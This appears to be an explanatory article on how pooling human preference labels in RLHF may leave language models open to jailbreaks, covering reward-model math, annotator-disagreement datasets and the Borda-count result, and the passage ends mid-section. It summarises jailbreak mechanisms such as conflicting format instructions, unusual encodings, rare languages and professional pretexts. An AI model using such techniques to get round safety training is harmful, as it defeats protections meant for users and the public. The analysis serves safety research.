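# Preference Aggregation in Feedback-Based Training and Jailbreak Vulnerability

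## How human judgements become a training signal, and what a jailbreak is

After its first round of training, a language model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions and does not tend to refuse dangerous ones. Developers then train it to do both, in large part by showing people pairs of answers and recording which one they prefer. Preference aggregation means combining such judgements, from several people, criteria or graders, into one training signal. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to give an answer it was trained to withhold. Some researchers argue that preference aggregation helps to explain jailbreaks, because combining the judgements, or the disagreement that the combining hides, leaves a weakness that a clever prompt can exploit.

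The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores each response. Finally, they train the policy, the language model that answers users, to write responses that score well. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and they use preference data for tasks where no such check exists.

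### From a choice to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking breaks up into pairs, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. Most prompts came from customers, so the contractors had to guess what the writer of each prompt wanted.

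Each comparison enters training as a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. To get from choices to numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

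Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. These scores imply a probability of 0.73 that a person will choose A. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together.

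Annotators often disagree. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Suppose ten people compare A and B, seven choose A and three choose B, and all ten comparisons go into the training data. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of A being preferred is 0.7, which means a score gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if all ten people were unsure and each picked A seven times in ten, so the scores can't be used to tell three firm dissenters from ten undecided people.

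### From a score to a policy

In the last step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that score well. Left alone, this process tends to find odd text that scores highly for bad reasons, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

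where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart their output probabilities lie, and $\beta$ sets the price of distance. Lambert derives the exact solution: the best policy gives each response its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

That exponent affects how much of the raters' disagreement carries over to the policy. With the same seven-to-three split, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 7/3 at $\beta = 1$, and by (7/3) to the tenth power, about 4,800, at $\beta = 0.1$. The three dissenters made the reward gap between A and B smaller, but a policy that optimises hard against that reward model will hardly ever give their answer. Real training runs do not reach the exact solution, so this is a general tendency, not a prediction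 for any given model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with $\beta \log \big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more likely the policy is than the starting model to give that response. As Lambert stresses, DPO still learns an implicit reward model inside the policy. It therefore still pools the comparisons. DPO training also often lowers the probability of the chosen response, though by less than that of the rejected one, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses that appear nowhere in the data. If so, training can move the policy towards answers that no annotator has judged.

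### Where the judgements are combined

When several people label the same item, developers may combine their judgements before training by keeping only the majority's choice. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as current practice, together with dropping or downweighting the items on which people disagree most. Keeping only the majority's choice discards more information than pooling. If the seven-to-three item enters the data as a single vote for A, the loss has no lowest point, because widening the gap between the scores for A and B always reduces it further. The gap stops growing only when training ends or some added restraint limits it. Developers can also discard the strength of each preference before training. Some early RLHF projects, including Anthropic's, asked annotators to mark their preference on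 an eight-point scale and then kept only the choice of A or B.

Developers then pool comparisons from many annotators into one dataset. The reward model receives the prompt and the responses, but not the name of the annotator who chose between them.

Preference data can also mix criteria. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset holds one set of comparisons in which annotators picked the more helpful response and another in which they picked the more harmless one. A developer who trains one reward model on both sets trains it to give a single score for two different criteria. To handle this conflict in InstructGPT, OpenAI told contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, even where a request was potentially harmful, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that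 any other choice in training would have required difficult design decisions, which the team left to later work.

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each criterion and add up the scores. Rubrics do something similar for a single prompt. An AI grader checks a response against a list of weighted requirements. In one rubric recipe that Lambert reproduces, the weights run from 1 to 5, with small negative weights for common mistakes. With a plain weighted sum, a response that fails a safety item can earn the points back on other items, unless the developer adds a veto.

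Graders are now a mix of humans and AI models. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, and one AI judgement less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisier but less biased than AI data. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares two responses using a principle drawn at random from a written list, so even a single AI grader can apply different criteria to different comparisons. The amounts of human and AI feedback used to train the latest commercial models are not public. In several recent recipes, including those for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, developers train around ten specialist models and then train one final model to imitate them all, so part of the weighing-up happens when the specialists are combined rather than in the preference data.

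Most of these steps lose information about where a judgement came from. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing part hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but does not reach the reward model as input. It writes a person's valuation of a response $a$ as $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context. This can be the annotator's identity, the criterion being used, a lapse of attention, or a fact that the annotator could see but the model could not. The reward model must score a response from $a$ alone, and its training data contain only choices averaged over every value of $z$. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Family income is not in the data, but most of the customers who rate the chatbot come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for poor students,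 so it learns to leave the grants out.

In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the same work, Hadfield-Menell (2023) presented detecting such hidden context as the main use of the team's method. The team also proved that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others.

### What a jailbreak is, and two explanations from 2023

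Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave the definition that much later work follows. A jailbreak attack takes a prompt that a model refuses and submits a modified version to get an on-topic answer to the original. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave such an answer, whether or not it was accurate. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, and reported that attacks based on their two explanations of why jailbreaks work succeeded on over 96% of the prompts they evaluated. Those models have long since been replaced, so the figure is out of date, but the explanations have held up better.

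The first explanation, competing objectives, is that developers train one model towards several goals that can conflict, and a jailbreak forces a choice between them. For example, an attacker might add harmless-looking instructions about the form of the answer that leave no natural room for a refusal, so the model has to either break the instructions or answer the harmful request. When Wei and colleagues replaced the key instruction with a neutral one, the effect on GPT-4 disappeared, which is decent evidence that the jailbreak worked because of the conflict and not just because the prompt was strange.

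Mismatched generalisation does not require a conflict between objectives. First-stage training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs that it was never trained to refuse. An unusual encoding, a rare language or an odd output format can be enough to get a harmful request past the safety training.

Both remain hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and says the specific reasons safeguards fail are still poorly understood.

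Siththaranjan and colleagues interpret competing objectives as helpfulness against harmlessness, the mixture in HH-RLHF, and conclude that hidden context can explain some jailbreaks. But the objectives Wei and colleagues list are language modelling, instruction following and safety. Language modelling comes from the first round of training, before annotators have compared anything. A model could have competing objectives even if its annotators had agreed on every item and its developers had never mixed two criteria in one reward model. Aggregation also plays no part in mismatched generalisation. So even if the aggregation account succeeded completely, it would explain only some jailbreaks, and what proportion is an empirical question.

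### Three claims and the chain behind them

"Aggregation causes jailbreaks" can mean three different things, and the evidence for one of them is often offered as evidence for another.

The pooled-objectives claim is that one score has to combine two criteria that can conflict. When a request is harmful, annotators judging helpfulness reward an answer that does what the user asked, while annotators judging harmlessness reward a refusal. On some of these prompts, the score favours the answer. This could happen even if one perfectly consistent person had supplied every label.

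The pooled-people claim is about annotators who apply the same criterion but reach different verdicts, because they hold different values or read the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" means informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Such disagreement could arise even if a dataset contained only harmlessness comparisons and every annotator answered honestly.

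The false-labels claim is that a few wrong labels can do disproportionate damage, because the reward model cannot distinguish a careless or malicious annotator from a good one. Siththaranjan and colleagues noted that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. The claim differs from the pooled-people claim in that the harm could occur even if everyone privately agreed. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a label is false only relative to a true preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotators have no settled preference behind their answer.

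Each claim depends on the same four causal steps. First, the labels must conflict with each other or with the truth. Second, that conflict must cause the reward model to score a harmful answer above a safe one (under DPO, this ranking is implicit in the policy itself). Third, the policy must learn from that ranking. Fourth, a prompt must elicit the harmful answer.

The last link constrains the others. A jailbroken model typically refuses the plain version of the request, so the ranking has to be right on the plain prompt and wrong on the modified one. This is easy to picture when objectives are pooled, because the modification makes the harmful answer look more helpful or the refusal less helpful. It is harder to picture when different people's judgements are pooled. Disagreement about values should produce inconsistent responses on contested topics whether or not anybody disguises the request,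 and many jailbreaks aim at material that nearly all annotators would presumably reject. False labels fit if they cluster on an unusual kind of prompt that has too few honest labels to outweigh them.

No single type of study covers the whole chain for a commercial model.

| What researchers do | Link they can test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Have several people label the same items | Whether labels conflict, and on which requests | Whether any model inherits the conflict |
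| Score pairs of safe and harmful answers with a reward model | Whether the harmful answer ranks higher | Whether a policy would learn to give it |
| Change the labels, train a policy, then attack it | The path from labels to harmful answers, for that dataset | Whether commercial training data have the same fault |
| Attack or inspect a finished model | Whether a prompt brings the harmful answer out | Which part of training is to blame |

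The jailbreak rate is the share of test pairs in which a reward model scores the jailbroken answer above the safe one, while the attack success rate is the share of jailbreak prompts to which a policy gives the harmful answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the jailbreak rate and wrote that they "expect" a policy trained on such scores to follow them, but they did not train one to test this. Outsiders who start from a finished model usually cannot trace a successful attack back to the preference labels because, according to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

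## How much annotators disagree about safety

People who judge the safety of the same items often disagree. The measured rate of disagreement depends on how a study counts it and which items the study includes. For some of the main datasets, researchers deliberately picked items that people were likely to disagree about.

### Counting disagreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. When few cases are marked unsafe, raw agreement can be high even if the raters mostly disagree about which ones are unsafe. Suppose two people check the same 100 requests and each marks ten as unsafe, but only three requests are on both lists. They agree on 86 of the 100, but 83 of those are requests that neither person flagged. Two people who each marked ten requests at random would agree on about 82.

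A chance-corrected measure subtracts this luck. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, the corrected figure is

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the example this is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each person had marked half of the requests as unsafe, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same raw agreement of 86% would give 0.72. This version, Cohen's kappa, works for two raters. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

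InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but correcting for chance lowers this to about 0.45, because two people choosing between two responses at random would agree about half the time.

Other studies measure the share of items on which all raters agree, which falls as the number of raters grows. For example, if there are two possible labels and each rater independently has a 90% chance of picking the more common one, three raters will be unanimous on 73% of items and ten raters on only 35%.

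### The main datasets

Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons are an early example. In its 2022 paper on the dataset, the company reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers, or roughly 0.26 after the same correction. In 2023 a team led by Google researchers released DICES, a set of chatbot conversations for studying disagreement about safety directly. It includes 350 conversations that more than a hundred people rated, along with details such as each rater's age and gender.

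HateXplain is an older dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined the individual labels and found that annotators disagreed on nearly half of the posts. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset of AI-generated images and their prompts, rated by people recruited in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) introduced PluriHarms, the newest of these datasets, in which 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 requests without seeing a chatbot's answers.

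| Dataset | Raters | Items | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, checked against Anthropic researchers | Pairs of responses | Choice of the better response | About 63% raw |
| HateXplain | Three per post | 20,148 posts | Hate speech, offensive or normal | Unanimous on 51.3% of 15,383 training posts |
| DIVE | 637 in total, 20 to 30 or more per image | 1,000 images with prompts | Five points, from not at all to completely harmful | 0.24, chance-corrected |
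| PluriHarms | 100 per request | 150 requests | 0 to 100 | Ratings most spread out on medium to fairly harmful requests |

These figures can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. For example, if every split in HateXplain was two against one, pairs of annotators agreed about 68% of the time, even though all three agreed on only 51.3% of posts.

The choice of items matters even more. Rastogi and colleagues took their images from a public contest in which people tried to get unsafe pictures out of image generators. Five raters trained in safety policy had already checked each entry. By their counts, all five raters agreed on whether the image was unsafe for 78% of the 5,219 entries. The team then gave priority to the entries with the most evenly split votes, and in the final thousand, all five agreed on only 42%. The share of images that all five had called unsafe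 fell from 44% to 5.5%.

Li and colleagues also favored requests of intermediate harmfulness. They used a language model to write 11 versions of each of 5,692 seed requests, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and then used an algorithm that aimed to select 64% of the requests from the three middle levels and 1% from the most harmful level. Both choices make sense for studying disagreement, but because of them, neither dataset can be used to estimate how often annotators disagree on ordinary safety data.

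### Four sources of disagreement

Two annotators can label the same item differently because one made a mistake, one had no settled opinion, they understood the question differently, or they hold different values. People who complain that training ignores minorities usually mean only the last kind of disagreement.

Careless mistakes are the simplest source of disagreement. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers from 1 to 100, one chatbot merely repeated the user's sentence. The same rater scored that response 47 once and 1 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that the rater probably hadn't read it properly the first time. More raters and better checks can deal with such errors.

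Muhumuza and colleagues tested whether annotator mistakes could explain the disagreements in HateXplain, where annotators also highlighted the words behind their labels. They looked at posts that some annotators called hateful and others merely offensive. For each pair of annotators who disagreed, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had highlighted. The result was at least one half for 58% of the pairs, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. Such overlap would be unlikely if one of the annotators had misread the post. Annotators could still have clicked the wrong label, and Muhumuza and colleagues accept that with three annotators per post they can't rule out a mistake behind any two-to-one split.

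The second source is people answering without a settled opinion. One PRISM rater scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish the first rater, who probably had no preference, from the second, who may have formed one on the spot, thinking of the answer as balanced one day and evasive the next. Of 44 cases in which somebody had rated an identical response at least 15 points apart, they put 25 in the first group and 14 in the second. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, these proportions don't show what share of all labels has no opinion behind it. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethics or politics.

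Raters can also understand the same question differently. DIVE asked its raters how harmful they found each image and how harmful other people would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, women averaged 1.08 on the first question and 1.33 on the second, while men averaged 0.85 and 1.24, so the gap between women and men narrowed from 0.23 to 0.09. If DIVE had asked only whether the image was harmful, some raters might have answered for themselves and others for the public, and the result would have looked like a difference in values. Repeating the question wouldn't expose this, because a rater who reads it the same way each time gives consistent answers.

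Raters' roles matter as well. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to play chatbot users with either an innocent or a malicious motive. Participants preferred a full answer to any kind of refusal in both cases, and the assigned motive barely affected their ratings. All the requests were ambiguous, such as one for classic jokes, so the result doesn't extend to flagrantly harmful requests. But it does suggest that annotators told to judge as the user would, as OpenAI's contractors were for InstructGPT's training data, will reward compliance more than annotators who judge as safety reviewers.

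Values clearly play some part. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online toxicity rated requests as more harmful on average, while more educated, male and liberal raters rated them as less harmful. But these effects were small. Raters' traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% once Li and colleagues let the traits interact, while features of the requests explained 27%. Traits also explained little of the disagreement in DIVE, where people of the same age group and ethnicity still disagreed a great deal. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.24 among all raters, 0.24 among men and 0.25 among women. It reached only 0.33 among young Black raters, the most cohesive of the age and ethnicity groups.

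Demographic traits are a poor proxy for values, so these results may understate how much values matter. Li and colleagues have better evidence that individual differences are real. They gave 100 of a person's ratings to GPT-4.1, which predicted that person's other 50 ratings with an average error of about 20 points out of 100. When they gave it the group's average ratings instead, the error was about 25 points. Random answers would not have reduced the error. Part of the improvement could still come from how people use the scale, since someone who rates everything highly is easy to predict.

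None of these studies measures how much of the disagreement comes from each of the four sources. The evidence does suggest that neither conflicting values nor noise alone can explain every disagreement.

### Are the labels preferences at all?

In April 2026 Ghafouri and colleagues argued that developers should establish whether labels reflect real preferences before asking how to combine them. RLHF assumes that people have preferences about responses, that the annotation task captures those preferences, and that combining labels recovers the truth when people disagree. Critics of aggregation usually challenge the third assumption, but Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two. If there is no preference behind a label, a better voting rule can't recover one, and there is no point in tailoring a model to the annotator who gave that label.

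Ghafouri and colleagues draw on about sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same policy question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking for the same inconsistency in annotation by repeating some items and rewording others. They calculate that a basic version, which repeats 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation job, would add $250. These repeats wouldn't catch raters who consistently read the instructions in different ways, so they recommend interviews and comparisons between groups to find those differences.

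This seems logically right, but how much it matters in practice depends on whether the unsettled answers lean in one direction. If they are random, they make the two responses look closer than they are but don't change which one is preferred, given enough labels. They do more harm if they lean in one direction, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe they do. When they split the PluriHarms raters into a more and a less consistent half, the less consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Pooling everyone would then make the combined judgement more permissive.

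They also write that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests. That figure is probably too high. In a simulation described in their appendix, they repeatedly drew five raters for each request and counted the request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the label on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The total is 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure seems to add together the results of two opposite filters. The figure for removing inconsistent raters should be 11.3%.

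The measure of inconsistency also has a problem. No rater in PluriHarms saw the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much a rater's scores varied across all the requests on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of requests. But the requests on a theme can range from mild to severe. A rater who carefully told them apart could look inconsistent, and one who treated everything about self-harm as very harmful would look consistent. This could explain at least some of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness. The flipped labels are also less surprising than they sound, because PluriHarms consists mostly of borderline requests, where a small shift in the pool of raters can change the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering labels this way would improve a reward model.

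### Flagrant and borderline requests

The request behind a jailbreak is often flagrantly harmful, so the claim that pooling people's preferences makes models vulnerable to jailbreaks depends largely on whether people disagree about such requests or mainly about borderline ones.

PluriHarms has the most direct evidence. Li and colleagues generated requests at levels from 0 to 1, and raters disagreed most about those at levels 0.4 to 0.8 and less about those at either end. One of the contested requests asked which objects are most often documented in academic literature on self-harm. The language model assigned the levels before anyone rated the requests, so the result isn't circular. But the target for the top level was 1% of requests, which is only one or two, and the raters' scale stopped at 100, which left them less room to disagree about the worst requests.

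In HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues found that annotators split on 35.5% of test posts with the majority label "normal", 67.9% of those labelled offensive and 50.5% of those labelled hate speech. The middle category is again the most contested, partly because annotators can depart from it in two directions. Many of the splits over hate speech may be about degree. The paper emphasises that every annotator considered the post either hateful or offensive in 42.6% of all split cases in the test set. In the other 57.4%, at least one annotator saw nothing wrong and at least one other did. Those posts make up more than a quarter of the whole test set, so disagreement about whether a post is harmful at all is also common.

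The votes behind DIVE suggest that raters agree more about severe content. When at least one of the five trained raters called an image unsafe, all five did in 67% of cases. However, these raters shared guidelines, and crowdworkers might agree less. Rastogi and colleagues report agreement among DIVE's own raters by demographic group, not by severity. The overall figures for HH-RLHF and InstructGPT don't separate flagrant requests from ordinary ones either.

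The best reason to doubt that people agree about dangerous requests comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who compared each person's ratings of pairs of PluriHarms requests with nearly the same meaning. For a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. For a borderline pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% did. For a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did, and one person scored the two versions 100 and 0. So unstable ratings aren't confined to borderline requests. But this is only one dangerous pair, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. The comparison also measures how consistent each rater is, not how much raters agree with each other.

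People seem to disagree most about borderline requests, but they also disagree somewhat about severe ones. The amount of disagreement matters because a small minority has little influence when labels are combined. If 5% of raters would prefer a harmful answer to a refusal, the harmful answer wins a majority vote among five random raters about 0.1% of the time. With 20% dissent it wins about 6% of the time, and with 40% about 32%. Five is a realistic number of raters, since Rastogi and colleagues note that real safety evaluations often use only three to five ratings per item. If a developer instead gives each comparison to one person and trains on all the labels, 5% of the labels will favour the harmful answer, but the best-fitting scores will still rank the refusal well above it.

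Disagreement between people could therefore explain why a model answers borderline questions inconsistently, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model helps with a flagrant request. One possible explanation is that disguised wording misleads annotators as well as the model. The two versions of the reactor request differed only in wording, but the average harm rating was 80 for the one with "ignoring alarms" and 65 for the one with "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". However, 65 is still well towards the harmful end of the scale, and the average hardly changed for the other two pairs.

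The reward model might also generalise from borderline requests to flagrant ones. If enough annotators reward detailed answers to people who say they are studying penetration testing, the model might learn to score detailed answers higher whenever the user gives a professional reason, and an attacker could give the same reason for a much more harmful request. Agreement figures can't show whether this happens, because it depends on how the model generalises. None of these datasets includes a more direct test of the labels, in which many people would choose between a refusal and a harmful answer to the same flagrant request, first stated plainly and then disguised.

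## What a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

When labels conflict, the training loss determines how they are converted into scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues derived a Borda ranking from the Bradley-Terry loss, and this ranking can put a harmful answer above a refusal even when the harm is much larger than the benefit.

### The Borda theorem

Take a fixed set of $n$ responses to one prompt. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of labels that prefer response $a$ to response $b$, averaged over the hidden context. The Borda count of $a$ is its average share of wins,

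$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

where the comparison of $a$ with itself counts as one half. The theorem assumes that developers collect unlimited comparisons, draw the pairs uniformly at random, and let the reward model give any response any score. A small penalty on large scores, with weight $\lambda$, ensures that the loss has a lowest point. Under these assumptions, the reward model scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count.

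The proof starts from the fact that, at the lowest point of the loss, changing any single score slightly makes no difference. The derivative with respect to each score $r(a)$ is therefore zero, which gives

$$\lambda\, r(a) + \sum_{c \neq a}\big[\sigma(r(a)-r(c)) - p(a,c)\big] = 0$$

up to a constant that $\lambda$ can absorb. Adding one half to both sums, for the comparison of $a$ with itself, and rearranging gives

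$$\lambda\, r(a) + \sum_{c}\sigma(r(a)-r(c)) = n\,\mathrm{BC}(a)$$

The left side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every response, because each response is compared against the same list of scores. A higher score therefore always goes with a higher Borda count. When $\lambda$ is tiny, the scores predict the right total number of wins for each response, but not necessarily the right result for each pair.

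Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses where this matters. Response $a$ is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest, $b$ is worth 3 in 90% of contexts and 1 in the rest, and $c$ is always worth 2. Expected utility is the average value over all contexts.

| Response | Wins | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 60% against $b$, 60% against $c$ | 6 | 0.57 |
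| $b$ | 40% against $a$, 90% against $c$ | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| $c$ | 40% against $a$, 10% against $b$ | 2 | 0.33 |

Response $a$ has by far the highest expected utility and wins a majority against each of the others, but $b$ gets the highest score because it beats $c$ so often. The scores that solve the equations with no penalty predict that $a$ will beat $b$ 46% of the time, although $a$ won 60% of the labels comparing the two.

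The team also checked the theorem in a small simulation. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its own value, while an option of 0.8 or more had a utility of either twice its value or zero, with equal probability. Expected utility therefore kept rising past 0.8, but the Borda count dropped at that point from about 0.9 to 0.45. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

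The theorem applies to any kind of hidden context, including pooled objectives, pooled people and false labels, so it can't show which of them caused a bad ranking.

### Comparisons record direction, not severity

In a hypothetical example, a developer collects labels on three responses to a dangerous request. The first complies, the second gives a partial answer and the third refuses. Annotators base 60% of the labels on helpfulness and 40% on harmlessness.

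| Response | Value by helpfulness | Value by harmlessness | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 1 | −10 | −3.4 | 0.567 |
| Partial answer | 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.500 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.433 |

The helpfulness and harmlessness rankings are exact opposites, so the fuller answer wins every comparison judged by helpfulness and loses every one judged by harmlessness. Because 60% of the labels in each pair are based on helpfulness, the fuller answer wins 60% of them. The labels record only which answer is preferred, so they don't reflect that the harm of complying is ten times the benefit. Every label would be the same even if complying were worth −1,000 by harmlessness.

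The score gap between complying and refusing is only about 0.54 here, but with $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of complying rather than refusing by about 230.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count equals a response's percentile among the available responses, averaged over hidden contexts. In the illustration, complying has a percentile of 0.83 by helpfulness and 0.17 by harmlessness. It already ranks last by harmlessness, so its percentile there can't fall further however dangerous it gets.

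Ignoring severity can also be useful. A rule that gave full weight to intense preferences would let a few people with extreme views outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be quite dangerous. Expected utility isn't neutral either, because someone has to judge how to put helpfulness and harmlessness on the same scale. The −10 in the illustration is one such judgement.

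Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can recover the severity from comparisons alone. Their proof uses two responses and two equally common contexts. Response $a$ is always worth 0. In one world, $b$ is worth 3 in the first context and −1 in the second, so its expected utility is 1 and it should rank above $a$. In another world, $b$ is worth 1 in the first context and −3 in the second, so its expected utility is −1 and it should rank below $a$. In both worlds, annotators choose $b$ half of the time. Any fixed method receives the same data in both worlds, no matter how many comparisons annotators make, and returns the same ranking, so it must be wrong in one of them.

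Recording who gave each label, or by which criterion, wouldn't solve this problem. In both worlds, $b$ wins in the first context and loses in the second, so the data would still be the same. Labels would need to carry some information about strength. Repeated choices can carry a little if people choose less consistently when two responses are close in value, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. But someone who always rejects both mildly harmful and catastrophic answers gives the same labels for both. The strength marks that Anthropic collected and then discarded are a more direct source. If annotators could report the values themselves, ordinary least-squares regression on those reports would recover expected utility, but it would also be affected by the unstable use of rating scales that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM.

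Knowing which response people preferred, without knowing how strongly, is sometimes enough to rank responses by expected utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry fit gives this ranking if hidden context adds independent random noise from the same distribution to every response, and the shape of that distribution meets a mild condition. Careless errors also leave the Borda ranking unchanged if they are equally likely on every label and affect fewer than half of the labels.

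The equal-noise condition fails for refusals and harmful answers, which are the case the pooled-objectives claim is about. The value of a detailed harmful answer depends heavily on whether the annotator judges helpfulness or harmlessness, while the value of a refusal varies little.

### How the other responses affect the ranking

In the illustration, the harmful answer ranks first because most labels favour it. But a harmful answer can also rank first when most labels favour the refusal, because a response's Borda count depends on how it compares with every other response in the set.

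*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If a colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. If green is removed, blue beats red by three votes to two, even though nobody has changed their preference between red and blue.

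They reproduced this with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. They generated 2,048 comparisons from the five people's preferences, trained a reward model on them, and then used reinforcement learning to train a policy to name a favourite colour. The policy almost always answered red when all three colours were available and blue when green was removed.

The same arithmetic applies to refusals. Suppose three in five labels are based on harmlessness and two on helpfulness, and the responses are a refusal, a polished harmful answer, and a clumsy, insulting harmful answer. The harmlessness ranking is refusal, polished answer, clumsy answer. The helpfulness ranking is polished answer, clumsy answer, refusal. These rankings have the same structure as those in the colour example. The refusal beats the polished answer by three to two, but the reward model scores the polished answer higher because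 it wins every comparison with the clumsy answer, while the refusal wins only three in five.

With enough clumsy answers, even a small minority could have this effect. If a share $m$ of labels follows helpfulness and the set contains $k$ clumsy answers, the polished harmful answer overtakes the refusal when

$$k > \frac{1-2m}{m}$$

One clumsy answer is enough when $m = 0.4$, while $m = 0.05$ requires 19. So a 5% minority could in principle determine whether the polished answer or the refusal ranks higher, even though it would lose easily if those were the only two options.

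That is a reason not to rely only on the share of annotators who prefer harmful answers, but the result depends on having 19 clumsy answers, which is a lot. It also requires the other 95% of labels to favour the polished harmful answer over every clumsy one. If harmlessness annotators think all the harmful answers are equally bad and choose between them at random, the 5% minority never wins, however many clumsy answers there are. Additional refusals would also help the original refusal, just as clumsy answers help the polished one. The effect is much more plausible when opinion is nearly evenly split, which is more common for borderline requests than for flagrant ones, as discussed in the previous section.

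### Why misreporting can pay

A response's score depends on its record against all the others, so annotators can help their favourite by voting against its main rival in comparisons that don't include the favourite.

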